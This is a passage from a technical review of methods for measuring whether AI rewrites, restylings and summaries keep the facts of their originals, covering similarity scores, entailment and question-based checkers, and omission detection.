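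| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.899 (GPT-5) | 0.946 (Muse-Glimmer, Qwen2.5) |
| Share of numbers that reappear | 0.748 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.904 (Muse-Glimmer) |
| Share of capitalised terms that reappear | 0.704 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.870 (Qwen2.5) |
| Length relative to the original | 0.901 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1.361 (Qwen3.8) |

Random pairs of different abstracts had an average similarity of only 0.109, so the rewrites stayed on their subjects. But they lost numbers more often than the table suggests, because an abstract with no numbers counts as having kept all of them, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Among the rest, Llama 4 Maverick kept an average of roughly 63 percent of the numbers, and Muse-Glimmer kept roughly 86 percent. Some of the missing numbers may be there in another form, since the check counts 0.37 as lost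 if the rewrite gives 37%.

The check uses capitalised terms as a proxy for names and technical terms, and applies the same rule to them. The heat-pump answer contains no names, so any rewrite of it would get a full score, even one on an unrelated topic.

Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites with their originals and noted changes that the four measures are poorly suited to finding. One rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. Another described a titration procedure that the original never mentioned. The number and term checks only test whether numbers and terms from the original appear in the rewrite, so they miss anything the rewrite adds. The readers listed the kinds of change that recurred but did not estimate how common each one was.

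### A false copy against a faithful restyling

An embedding represents a text's subject, wording, style, length and facts in one vector, so a single fact may affect it very little. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, built a test of this called FOF-Bench, with 83,263 sets of three texts. Each set starts with a passage from Wikipedia, a research abstract, a short everyday story or a logic exercise. A language model, Mistral Small, then wrote two versions of it. One was a longer restyling, with instructions not to add, remove, reorder or contradict any fact. The other was a near-copy with one deliberate error, such as a different name or number, a swapped cause and effect, or a changed order of events.

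In one set, the original sentence reports calculations of the energy that charged particles lose as they move outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes only "magnesium" to "beryllium". The restyling keeps "magnesium" but opens with "In this highly detailed scientific work" and expands the sentence from 18 words to 39.

A useful measure of drift would put the magnesium version closer to the original. Adeola tested a small embedding model with no special training for the task on 8,327 test sets, and the false near-copy scored closer to the original than the restyling did in 99.58 percent of them. The near-copies had an average similarity of 0.992, and the restylings 0.827. In almost every set, any threshold low enough to accept the restyling would also have accepted the near-copy.

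Length explains part of this result. The restylings averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and the near-copy's lead was widest where restyling had expanded the text most. Even in the quarter of sets with the least expansion, the near-copy led by 0.119 on average. But FOF-Bench has no restylings matched to the originals' length, so it can't fully separate the effects of length and wording. The comparison between a tiny error and a complete restyling is also deliberately extreme, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a 99.58 percent error rate in ordinary use.

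Some of the restylings are not strictly faithful either. The restyled magnesium example describes the calculations as "comprehensive", but the original does not. Adeola did not have people check the generated texts, so the number of such errors is unknown.

Adeola then trained the embedding model on other sets from the same collection. For an original *A* and its restyling *P*, the training minimised this quantity:

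> loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*A*, *P*) ÷ 0.05) ÷ Σ exp(*s*(*A*, *D*) ÷ 0.05) ]

Here *s* is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over every candidate text *D* in the training batch: the restyling, its false near-copy, and the versions of other passages. The loss falls as the original becomes more similar to its restyling than to the other candidates. The table shows what changed, including on tasks outside FOF-Bench.

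| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Restyling closer to the original than the false copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Average similarity of restylings | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average similarity of false copies | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy at sorting sentence pairs into entailment, contradiction or neither | 71% | 53% |
| Correlation with experts' ratings of whether summaries fit their articles | 0.21 | 0.02 |
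| Accuracy at retrieving other versions of the same text | 98.8% | 88.4% |

The restyling now scored 0.033 higher than the false copy on average, but the false copy still scored higher in about seven sets out of ten, because the restyling led by wide margins in a minority of sets and trailed by small ones in the rest. Choosing the higher-scoring text would therefore have been right about three times in ten, compared with five for random choice.

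The training also made the scores fall sharply when a text left something out. Experts gave one football summary full marks for consistency with its article, but training lowered its similarity to the article from 0.91 to 0.45. An evaluator of drift wants to detect omissions, but this score doesn't separate them from errors. Training could also raise the score of an inaccurate summary. One summary of an article about Liverpool combined the right names with false claims, and its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

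### Few surviving facts, high BERTScore

BERTScore can stay high even after a text has lost most of its facts. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted parts of BBC news articles and had Google's Gemini reconstruct the full text from what was left. This produces rewrites with a controlled amount of damage, though they differ from shortened answers because they are roughly as long as the original and the model has guessed at the gaps.

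Four annotators compared 54 reconstructions with their originals, without knowing how much text the researchers had deleted. They marked each fact on a list of three to five from the original as preserved, distorted or missing. When half the text had remained before reconstruction, 52 percent of the facts survived. That share fell to 21 percent when 30 percent of the text had remained, and to 3 percent when 10 percent had. At this heaviest level of compression, BERTScore was still near 0.84.

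Yet across the 54 reconstructions, BERTScore and the share of surviving facts had a rank correlation of 0.776. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the reconstructions in exactly the same order. To see how a score can track the facts so well and still be so high when almost none survive, suppose it followed this rule:

> score = 0.84 + 0.16 × (share of facts preserved)

A similarity score could correlate perfectly with the number of facts a text preserves and still be 0.84 for a text that preserves none, because correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together.

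Any two fluent news stories get a fairly high BERTScore because they use many of the same words in similar ways, so most tokens in one have a fairly close match in the other. In another test, Zou and colleagues deleted characters at regular intervals instead of whole words. When they deleted half the characters, the reconstructions preserved almost none of the facts, but their BERTScore stayed above 0.80.

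The correlation of 0.776 also pools three levels of damage, so much of it may come from easy comparisons between lightly and heavily damaged texts. BERTScore is less reliable for choosing between methods that do similar amounts of damage. When half the text was kept, reconstructions from the deletion rule with the highest BERTScore contained 65 percent of the original's names, while those from two rules with slightly lower scores contained 72 and 76 percent.

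ROUGE-L was a clearer warning, falling to 0.14 on the most heavily compressed texts that the annotators read. It suited this experiment because the aim was to restore the original wording. Restyling is supposed to change the wording, so a low ROUGE-L there doesn't indicate drift.

### Do models keep the meaning?

Two studies that relied mainly on embeddings seem to disagree about whether models preserve meaning when they edit people's writing. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that even grammar-only edits shift the meaning, while Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, concluded that models retain the core content when they polish a text.

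Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. They turned each draft and its revision into vectors, reduced these to two dimensions for plotting, and measured how far each essay had moved. The students' own revisions moved the essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

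The distance depended heavily on the instruction. Under one embedding model, a request to revise for grammar moved the essays by 0.039 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 with GPT-5 mini. An instruction labeled "minimal" moved them by 0.24 to 0.35 with the same two models, but it asked for a rewrite at a similar word count, which is not a minimal edit. Under a second embedding model, the grammar shifts were only 0.012 and 0.013. The shifts roughly tripled when the request included an expert's feedback on the essay. Some of that feedback was about the argument, so the models may have changed the content because they were following it.

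The edited sentences are better evidence that meaning changed. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

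Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite texts following 12 instructions, such as to polish a text or make it more formal. The originals included Reddit stories, research abstracts and speeches from the US Congress. The embedding similarity was above 0.95 in 87 percent of comparisons. FOF-Bench used a different embedding model, but its near-copies averaged 0.992 with a false fact in each, so a similarity above 0.95 does not prove that the claims survived. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of texts and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. The top grade allowed "minor differences" in information, and a reader could easily class a change from "may" to "will" as minor.

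The two studies may even have found similar amounts of movement and described them differently. For vectors of length 1, distance and similarity are related like this:

> distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, which is about the size of the "minimal" shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues consider large. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different embedding models and a two-dimensional plot leaves out some of the movement. Still, a text can score as very similar to its original even when it has changed more than its author would have changed it.

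The essay study shows that models tend to revise more heavily and more uniformly than students, though some of that change is in style. Its grammar example shows that a model can alter claims when asked only to fix the grammar. The high similarity scores in the other study show that models kept to the subject of the original text. Neither study compared the claims in the original and rewritten texts, so we can't tell from them how often claims changed.

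### Screening with cheap scores

Simple scores are most useful for finding the rewrites that need a closer look. A number check is especially practical because it gives the evaluator an exact item to search for. It should flag numbers missing from the rewrite and numbers that appear only there, since an added number may belong to an invented claim. The check will still miss numbers that have swapped places. For example, a rewrite saying that 18 offices cut their heating bills by 40 percent would pass because both numbers are in the original answer.

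A flagged item can be a distortion of something in the original rather than an invention. Zou and colleagues ran a name check in reverse. For the two deletion rules that the annotators had reviewed, about a quarter of the names in the reconstructions at the heaviest compression had no match in the original, but most of these were distorted versions of real names. The annotators confirmed an invented claim in only 4 of the 54 reconstructions they reviewed, three of them at the heaviest compression.

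Low embedding similarity can show that a model answered a different question or processed the wrong file, and a length check detects heavy cuts. BERTScore can rank rewriting methods when they differ widely. Zou and colleagues compared it with ROUGE-L and two other word-based scores at nine levels of deletion. At five levels, the same rule did best on all four scores. At the other four, the top two rules differed by at most 0.004 on BERTScore.

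Some experiments approve rewrites that have a high similarity score, but neither a high score nor matching names and numbers can show that a rewrite is faithful. A rewrite can drop "probably" or extend a finding from some patients to all of them while keeping every name and number and barely changing the wording. An evaluator can estimate how many such changes get through by comparing the claims in a random sample of approved rewrites with those in the originals.

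## Finding claims the original does not support

To calculate claim support, an evaluator must decide whether the original states or implies each of the rewrite's claims. Researchers have built programs that do this, mostly to catch invented statements in summaries. Entailment checkers estimate whether a claim must be true if the original is. Question-based checkers turn the claim into a question and check whether the answer in the original matches the claim.

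### Testing for entailment

An entailment checker is a language model trained on labelled pairs of texts. It takes the original and one claim from the rewrite, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the claim follows from the original (support), that it contradicts the original (contradiction), and that it does neither (neutral). The engineer's statement that no customer wanted the old boiler back should come out as neutral, and a statement that heating bills rose as a contradiction. The evaluator counts a claim as supported if its support probability is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

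Many early checkers compared the claim with one sentence of the original at a time and kept the highest support score. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-sentence original and the false summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks".

| Sentence in the original | Contradiction | Neutral | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Knicks beat the Rockets. | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
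| The fans were excited. | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The highest support is 0.08, so the summary correctly fails. But the 0.08 comes from the irrelevant sentence about the fans, and the 0.90 for contradiction doesn't affect the score. An evaluator who wants to know whether a failed claim is a distortion or an addition should keep the contradiction probabilities too.

Long originals need another step. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used embedding similarity to find the *K* sentences in a document that were closest to each summary sentence. They added the neighbouring sentences to make *K* short passages, and the checker scored the summary sentence against each one:

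> sentence score = the highest of the *K* support scores
>
> text score = the average of all the sentence scores

This procedure can give a low score to a claim that the original supports, either because the search misses the right passage or because the evidence is split between two passages and neither supports the claim on its own. Averaging the scores can also hide invented claims. Suppose a checker gives 0.95 to each of the eight faithful claims in the full-length engineer's answer and 0.05 to each of the two invented ones. The average is 0.77, the same as for a text in which all ten claims score 0.77. A list of the claims that score below the threshold is more useful than the average.

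Passage length also affects the scores. Mujahid and colleagues used a checker called AlignScore to score summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. For the same summaries and judgments, the average score was 0.36 when each passage was a single sentence, 0.52 when it also included one neighbouring sentence on each side, and 0.64 when it included two on each side.

### Asking the original a question

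Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. In the version by Fabbri and colleagues, the check has four steps:

1. Pick a noun phrase from the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. Have a model write a question with that answer: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
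3. Have another model answer the question from the original: "the Rockets".
4. Score how well the two answers match. Here the score is 0.20.

If the original contains no answer, the question scores zero. The method discards any question that the summary can't answer, since it is probably faulty. The final score is the average of the remaining questions' scores. Each low-scoring question shows which detail went wrong, which a bare entailment score does not.

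In the heat-pump example, this method would catch the engineer's invented career, because the original has no answer to "How many heat pumps has the speaker fitted?" It would partly catch the change from "roughly 18 percent" to "exactly 18 percent". Two of the three words match, so a score based on word overlap would be 0.67. But it would probably miss the main change in the confident version, from "would probably" to "will", because that change is in the verb and the questions are about nouns. The likely question is "What will lower your office's running costs?", and the answer is "a heat pump" in both texts. An entailment checker at least takes the whole sentence as input, including the verb.

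On a benchmark of summaries, Fabbri and colleagues' checker outperformed the best entailment checker of the time, and a combination of the two did better still.

### The leading checkers

FactCC, an entailment checker from 2020, was trained on artificial errors and gave a whole document one score. AlignScore (2023) was trained on several tasks at once, including entailment, question answering and summarisation. To handle evidence scattered across sentences, MiniCheck (2024) trained a small model partly on documents written by GPT-4. Each fact in these documents followed only from two sentences taken together, and GPT-4 also wrote versions with one of the two missing. The small model matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost, without first splitting sentences into smaller claims.

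*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that most new checkers report. Its test set now has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a given document. Models wrote most of the claims, and the documents include news stories, interviews and Wikipedia passages. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which is 50 percent for random guessing:

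> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

In mid-November 2026 the top five systems were Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max (79.5), Cloudflare's Clef (79.0), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5). All five are decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) combined two decision models with a general-purpose one in a system they sell. It scored 79.51, effectively a tie for first place.

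Progress has been slow. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a score of 77.4 for the largest MiniCheck model and 78.1 for its own, much smaller model. General entailment models are a poor substitute for specialised ones or for large language models. *Peerify* (2026) tested several on claims from peer reviews, and they did much worse than the best language model.

Evaluators with similar overall scores can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 benchmark claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3 percent and Astra's was 73.8 percent, but Jev accepted 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1 percent. Astra also cost 187 times as much. For measuring drift, the share of unsupported claims an evaluator catches matters at least as much as its overall score, because those are the claims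 it is meant to find.

Even the best checkers would badly underestimate the support of a faithful rewrite. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted an average of 81.9 percent of supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of unsupported ones. Suppose a rewrite makes 100 claims, 95 of them supported. At those rates, the system would correctly flag about four unsupported claims and wrongly flag 17 supported ones. Measured support would be 79 percent instead of 95. An evaluator who knows the two rates can correct for this:

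> true support = (measured support + share caught − 1) ÷ (share accepted + share caught − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.789 + 0.772 − 1) ÷ (0.819 + 0.772 − 1), or 0.95. The correction estimates only the overall share of supported claims, so it doesn't show which of the 21 flagged claims are really unsupported. The rates also depend heavily on the text. The same system accepted 96 percent of the supported claims in one dataset and 60.5 percent in another, so an evaluator has to estimate the rates from a hand-labelled sample of the rewrites being evaluated.

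One of the 11 datasets pairs full-length news articles with summaries several sentences long, so it is a reasonable stand-in for shortened answers. Hobbs and Hinson's system had the best published score on this dataset, but it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of its component models caught 21 on its own. Most of the errors that only the full system caught were single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. Checking the summary one sentence at a time accounted for about half of the cases that the full system got right and the single model got wrong.

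### Edits that should not change the score

If a checker measures only support, rewording a summary without changing its facts should not change its score. Mujahid and colleagues tested this on 711 summaries, listed in their datasets as human-written, of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. The team had GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, reducing the range of its vocabulary, shortening it, rephrasing statements as equivalent negatives ("not inexpensive" for "expensive"), and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. For the first six edits, the team instructed GPT-4o not to omit information or change the meaning.

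Six checkers then scored the summaries against their sources. The table shows the average scores for five of the edits to the legal summaries, where scores changed most.

| Checker | Unedited | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
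| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

AlignScore gave simplified text 0.56 and paraphrased text 0.38, although neither edit had changed a fact. An evaluator using it to compare two style instructions could wrongly conclude that simplifying is much safer than paraphrasing. MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier. On the legal summaries, no edit other than negation changed either metric's average score by more than 0.06.

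The drop for negated summaries is harder to interpret, because many of the lower scores may have been correct. Mujahid and colleagues see the drop as a failure to recognise logically equivalent statements, but some of the negated statements were not equivalent. In one original, reliable performance across different fluid flows was an unsolved problem. In the edited version, ensuring "unreliable performance" across them "remains solved". A separate entailment model found contradictions in 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, and in at most 5.2 percent for any other edit. The researchers expected some contradictions, since GPT-4o could spread a negation over several sentences, but no person checked the edits.

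The checkers also scored the unedited texts very differently. AlignScore gave the science fiction summaries an average of 0.18, while MiniCheck gave them 0.56. Equal scores from two checkers therefore don't mean equal support, and a low score doesn't show that a text contains many invented claims. A steady score doesn't prove that a checker is good either, since a program that returned 0.84 for every text would pass this test perfectly. A good checker's score also has to change when an edit changes a fact.

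### An audit of rewritten web pages

In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for unsupported claims in a large set of rewrites. They simulated website owners who keep rewriting their pages to rank higher in AI search. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote product descriptions, news articles and other web documents over 20 rounds, with instructions to preserve every factual claim and invent nothing. The system rejected any rewrite more than 50 percent longer or shorter than the version before it.

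Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared 3,472 of the accepted rewrites with the versions they came from.

| Result | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Passed every check | 93.0% |
| Contained fabricated content | 3.4% |
| Lost a citation | 2.3% |
| Lost a quotation | 2.1% |

The three kinds of failure add up to 7.8 percent, more than the 7.0 percent that failed, so some rewrites failed in more than one way. These are shares of documents, so a page with one invented claim counts the same as a page with ten. The audit checked for lost citations and quotations but not for other lost information, so a page could lose half its other claims and still pass. Gao and colleagues also don't report how often the auditing model was right, so the 3.4 percent can't be corrected as described above.

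The instructions may have caused some of the fabrication. When quotations were associated with a high rank, the rewriting model was told to "Add direct quotations attributed to experts or sources" and also not to invent quotes. If the page quoted nobody, the model couldn't follow both instructions. A plain request to change the tone doesn't create this conflict, so its fabrication rate could be lower.

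Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising documents, reports higher rates. Its October 2026 table, which Hobbs and Hinson cite, lists rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. The models, texts and checkers all differ from those in the audit, so the gap is weak evidence about whether summarising is riskier than restyling.

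### Podcasts checked turn by turn

Turning a document into a conversation changes its style more than most rewrites do. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had five models turn 1,500 documents into scripts for a host and an expert. The documents were research papers, court judgments, government reports, company reports and medical articles. GPT-4o scored how well the document supported each speaker's turn, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Each script's score was the average of its turns' scores.

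GPT-4o's own scripts did best, with an average of 3.89. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, also rated them better than its own, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the result. Across all the models, scripts based on research papers averaged 3.38 and those based on government reports 4.05.

Some of the unsupported statements were true. In an example from Google's NotebookLM, the speakers discuss a 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models and mention ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. That is correct, but ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017, so the claim can't have come from the paper.

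Ten people also rated 328 of the turns. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.63 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.43 for the best word-overlap score and 0.28 for the better of two BERTScore measures. GPT-4o was the best of the automatic methods, but its ratings still differed from people's fairly often.

Scoring a script turn by turn is convenient but gives only a coarse measure of drift. A score of 3 means that a turn mixes supported and unsupported material, but it doesn't show how much there is of each. The scale also applies to questions, so a host who asks why a topic matters can lose points for straying from the document, even though the question makes no claim. A claim-by-claim check would exclude the host's question and count each of the expert's unsupported claims.

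Dutta and colleagues also used a support check to repair scripts as the models wrote them. A small model flagged suspect turns, and the scriptwriting model revised each one using only facts from the document. This raised the average score for GPT-4o's scripts from 4.0 to 4.4 on 20 documents of kinds that were not in the small model's training data.

### Why a conclusion by itself scores perfectly

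All these methods start from the rewrite and look for support in the original. In terms of sets, claim support is 1 whenever the rewrite's claims all lie within the set of things the original states or implies, however few claims the rewrite makes. Deleting claims from a perfect rewrite can't lower its score until nothing is left. Suppose an instruction to be as brief as possible reduces the heat-pump answer to this:

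> A heat pump would probably lower your office's running costs.

The original states the bare conclusion, so its support is 1/1. The four-claim short version scores 4/4, and the full-length engineer's answer scores 8/10. Support therefore ranks the bare conclusion above the engineer's answer, which includes every caveat but adds two claims the original does not support. Only the engineer's answer would tell the manager of a draughty office about the insulation problem.

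Weakened claims also pass this check. If the original says a heat pump will probably lower your office's running costs, it supports the claim that one "might". It also supports "some offices in a trial had lower heating bills", which leaves out the average saving of 18 percent. A rewriter could therefore get a perfect score by hedging every claim until it was useless. A story can also pass if all its sentences are true but none names the person responsible.

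In the stress test, GPT-4o cut one science fiction summary from about 340 words to 120, although it was told to leave nothing out. One lost detail was that the imprisoned women had only rotten grass mats to sit on. Across all the science fiction summaries, shortening lowered MiniCheck's average score only from 0.56 to 0.53. Without the original summary, a reader could not tell from either score that anything was missing.

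The podcast study shows the same gap between models, which measuring only support would have missed. Scripts by LLaMA 3.3 70B were about as well supported as those by Qwen2.5-72B. But when GPT-4o separately rated how much of each document's important content the scripts covered, LLaMA averaged 2.75 out of 5 and Qwen averaged 4.37.

Detecting omissions requires the reverse check, which tests whether the original's claims appear in the rewrite. *QuestEval* (2021) checked both directions by answering questions about the summary from the source and questions about the source from the summary, then combined the results into one score. Fabbri and colleagues objected that questions drawn from the source confuse completeness with accuracy, because a summary can leave out a minor detail and still be accurate. Their objection applies only to the combined score, since separate scores would measure the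 two independently.

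## Compression: measuring what was left out

A shortened answer can mislead even if the original supports every word of it, because readers can't tell which claims are missing. Omission may be the most common failure of AI summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements.

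To measure omission, an evaluator has to judge whether a claim is missing from the rewrite and, if it is, whether its absence matters, since a much shorter answer has to leave something out.

### Why omissions are hard to spot

An evaluator who checks each claim in the rewrite against the original can find invented claims but not omitted ones, because omitted claims don't appear in the rewrite.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how much this handicaps model judges. They built 500 pairs of medical consultation notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. Clinicians wrote the original versions of most of the notes, which the researchers repaired before planting the errors. Judges of eight designs read the consultation transcript and scored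 each note. On a measure of how well they told the flawed note from the sound one, where guessing earns 0.5, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing concrete to check. The results of *AbsenceBench* (2025), a simpler test of whether models notice missing text, are consistent with this. Models did worse when there were fewer gaps to find, and much better when a placeholder marked each gap. But an evaluator can't add placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are.

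The procedure behind claim retention did help. It lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the sound ones. A single long prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent. Even the single prompt missed more than three in five of the notes with omissions.

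Deleting a sentence also doesn't always delete the claim it makes. About a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place, and 44 percent of attempts to completely remove a fact failed, mostly because some trace of it survived or the note no longer read naturally. If the heat-pump answer had ended with advice to insulate the building first, a rewrite could drop the sentence about poorly insulated buildings and still convey part of the caveat. An evaluator therefore has to search the whole rewrite for a claim.

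### Which omissions matter

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave facts out, so their benchmark tests only whether facts are kept. To judge whether a note is good enough, an evaluator also needs to know how important each missing claim was.

Importance ratings help separate the loss caused by a tight length limit from the loss caused by a poor choice of claims. The short version of the heat-pump answer keeps four of the eight claims: the conclusion, the trial's size, the average saving and the maintenance cost. Its weighted retention is 0.50, using the earlier importance ratings. A rewrite that kept the four most important claims (the conclusion, the saving, the insulation caveat and the electricity price) would score 0.75. So half of the loss was unavoidable for any rewrite with four claims, and the other half came from keeping less important ones.

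These calculations depend on reliable importance ratings. When Fox and colleagues had two models rate the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, the models' agreement had a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.662, but this was a different pair rating a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

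### Learning importance from past summaries

Lin and colleagues determined what matters by looking at what clinicians had kept, rather than by asking a model. When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a short account of the stay from hundreds of sentences of notes. Each sentence the clinician used or ignored is evidence of what they thought important.

OmitEHR scores salience (whether a sentence belongs in the summary) separately from coverage (whether the summary includes it). The researchers took 5,000 hospital stays with 2.9 million sentences of notes, and GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary had stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. To check a new summary, that model ranks every sentence in the patient's notes, and a model judge looks for the top 100 in the summary:

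> possible omissions = the 100 most salient sentences − those the summary covers

In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each summary, without knowing whether they came from OmitEHR or from a similar system in which GPT-5-mini rated salience directly.

| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates salience |
|---|---|---|
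| Possible omissions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Average per summary, at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Average per summary, both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR clearly gave the clinicians more useful candidates. But for half of the omissions that one clinician confirmed, the other disagreed, so even experts with the full record often differ on what a summary needs. The researchers also included no decoys, such as sentences the summary already covered, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians would confirm anything they were shown.

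The average of 5.64 does not include every important omission in a summary. Counting them all would have meant reading about 580 sentences per stay, which was beyond the study's budget. In a larger test against GPT-5-mini's labels, the top 100 sentences contained only 52 percent of the salient ones, partly because an average stay had about 220 salient sentences.

A model trained on past summaries also learns their writers' habits. If clinicians routinely leave out something important, the model will learn to ignore it. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts of the consultations and found material discrepancies in every one. In one of the two collections, missing facts made up 56 percent of all discrepancies. Chatbot answers present an even more basic obstacle, because no comparable archive shows which parts of an answer about heat pumps an expert would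 keep.

### Altering a fact in the original

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) look for omissions by altering one fact in the original and measuring whether the rewrite becomes less probable, rather than by searching the rewrite for the missing claim.

A language model can calculate how probable one text is given another. Suppose an evaluator edits the heat-pump answer to say that savings were smaller in buildings with old windows instead of poorly insulated ones. The engineer's full-length version mentions poor insulation, so it should be less probable given the edited answer. The short version mentions neither windows nor insulation, so its probability should hardly change.

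> effect = (average log-probability of the rewrite's tokens after the original) − (the same average after the altered original)

A large effect suggests that the rewrite includes the fact, and an effect near zero suggests that it doesn't. Because the effect depends on the replacement chosen, the method averages it over up to three replacements.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 facts from meeting transcripts. For each fact, they used a summary that included it and a copy edited by fixed rules to omit it. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen summary without the fact as more suspicious than one with it. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

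| Change to the transcript | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fact altered, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Fact altered once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Fact deleted | 0.731–0.787 |
| Unrelated passage deleted | 0.493–0.527 |
| Alteration borrowed from another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Fact altered once, minus the effect of a harmless rewording | 0.591–0.624 |

The best competitor, an entailment model that checked whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.640. Unrelated deletions had almost no effect, so the method responds to the chosen fact, but it also responds to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" in the transcript with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries, although the meaning was the same. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording, the method did no better than the entailment model. This is a serious weakness for restyled answers,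 which deliberately change the original wording.

Some of the test summaries weakened a fact instead of omitting it. One changed "nearly three quarters" of primary schools to "a large share", and another changed "titanium" to "lighter alloy". The results therefore partly reflect distortion, which may be useful because a lost qualifier is easy to miss. With one of the models, the single-alteration version scored 0.766 on qualifications, 0.888 on quantities and 0.719 on the reasons for decisions, though each of these groups had only 20 to 24 facts.

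The evaluator still has to choose which facts to test, so COVERAGE-TRACE addresses only whether a claim is absent. Judging whether the missing claim is important would require a separate measure, such as OmitEHR's salience model.

### Questioning the shortened text

The question-based check also works in reverse, with questions written from the original and answered from the rewrite. The short heat-pump answer, for example, leaves "Where were the savings smaller?" unanswered.

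*Telegraph English* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a compressed notation that replaces phrases with symbols and puts one fact on each line. A model converted 4,081 passages of up to 1,000 words from reports, narratives and conversations, cutting tokens by an average of 41.5 percent. The passages were source documents, not chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, and several models answered them from the original text and from the compressed text.

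One set of questions covered main points. A smaller set covered details that compression was likely to destroy, such as exact figures, conditions and exceptions, and its wrong options were close to the truth (4.3 percent instead of 4.8, for example).

| Model answering | Loss on main points | Loss on fine details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 points | Not tested |
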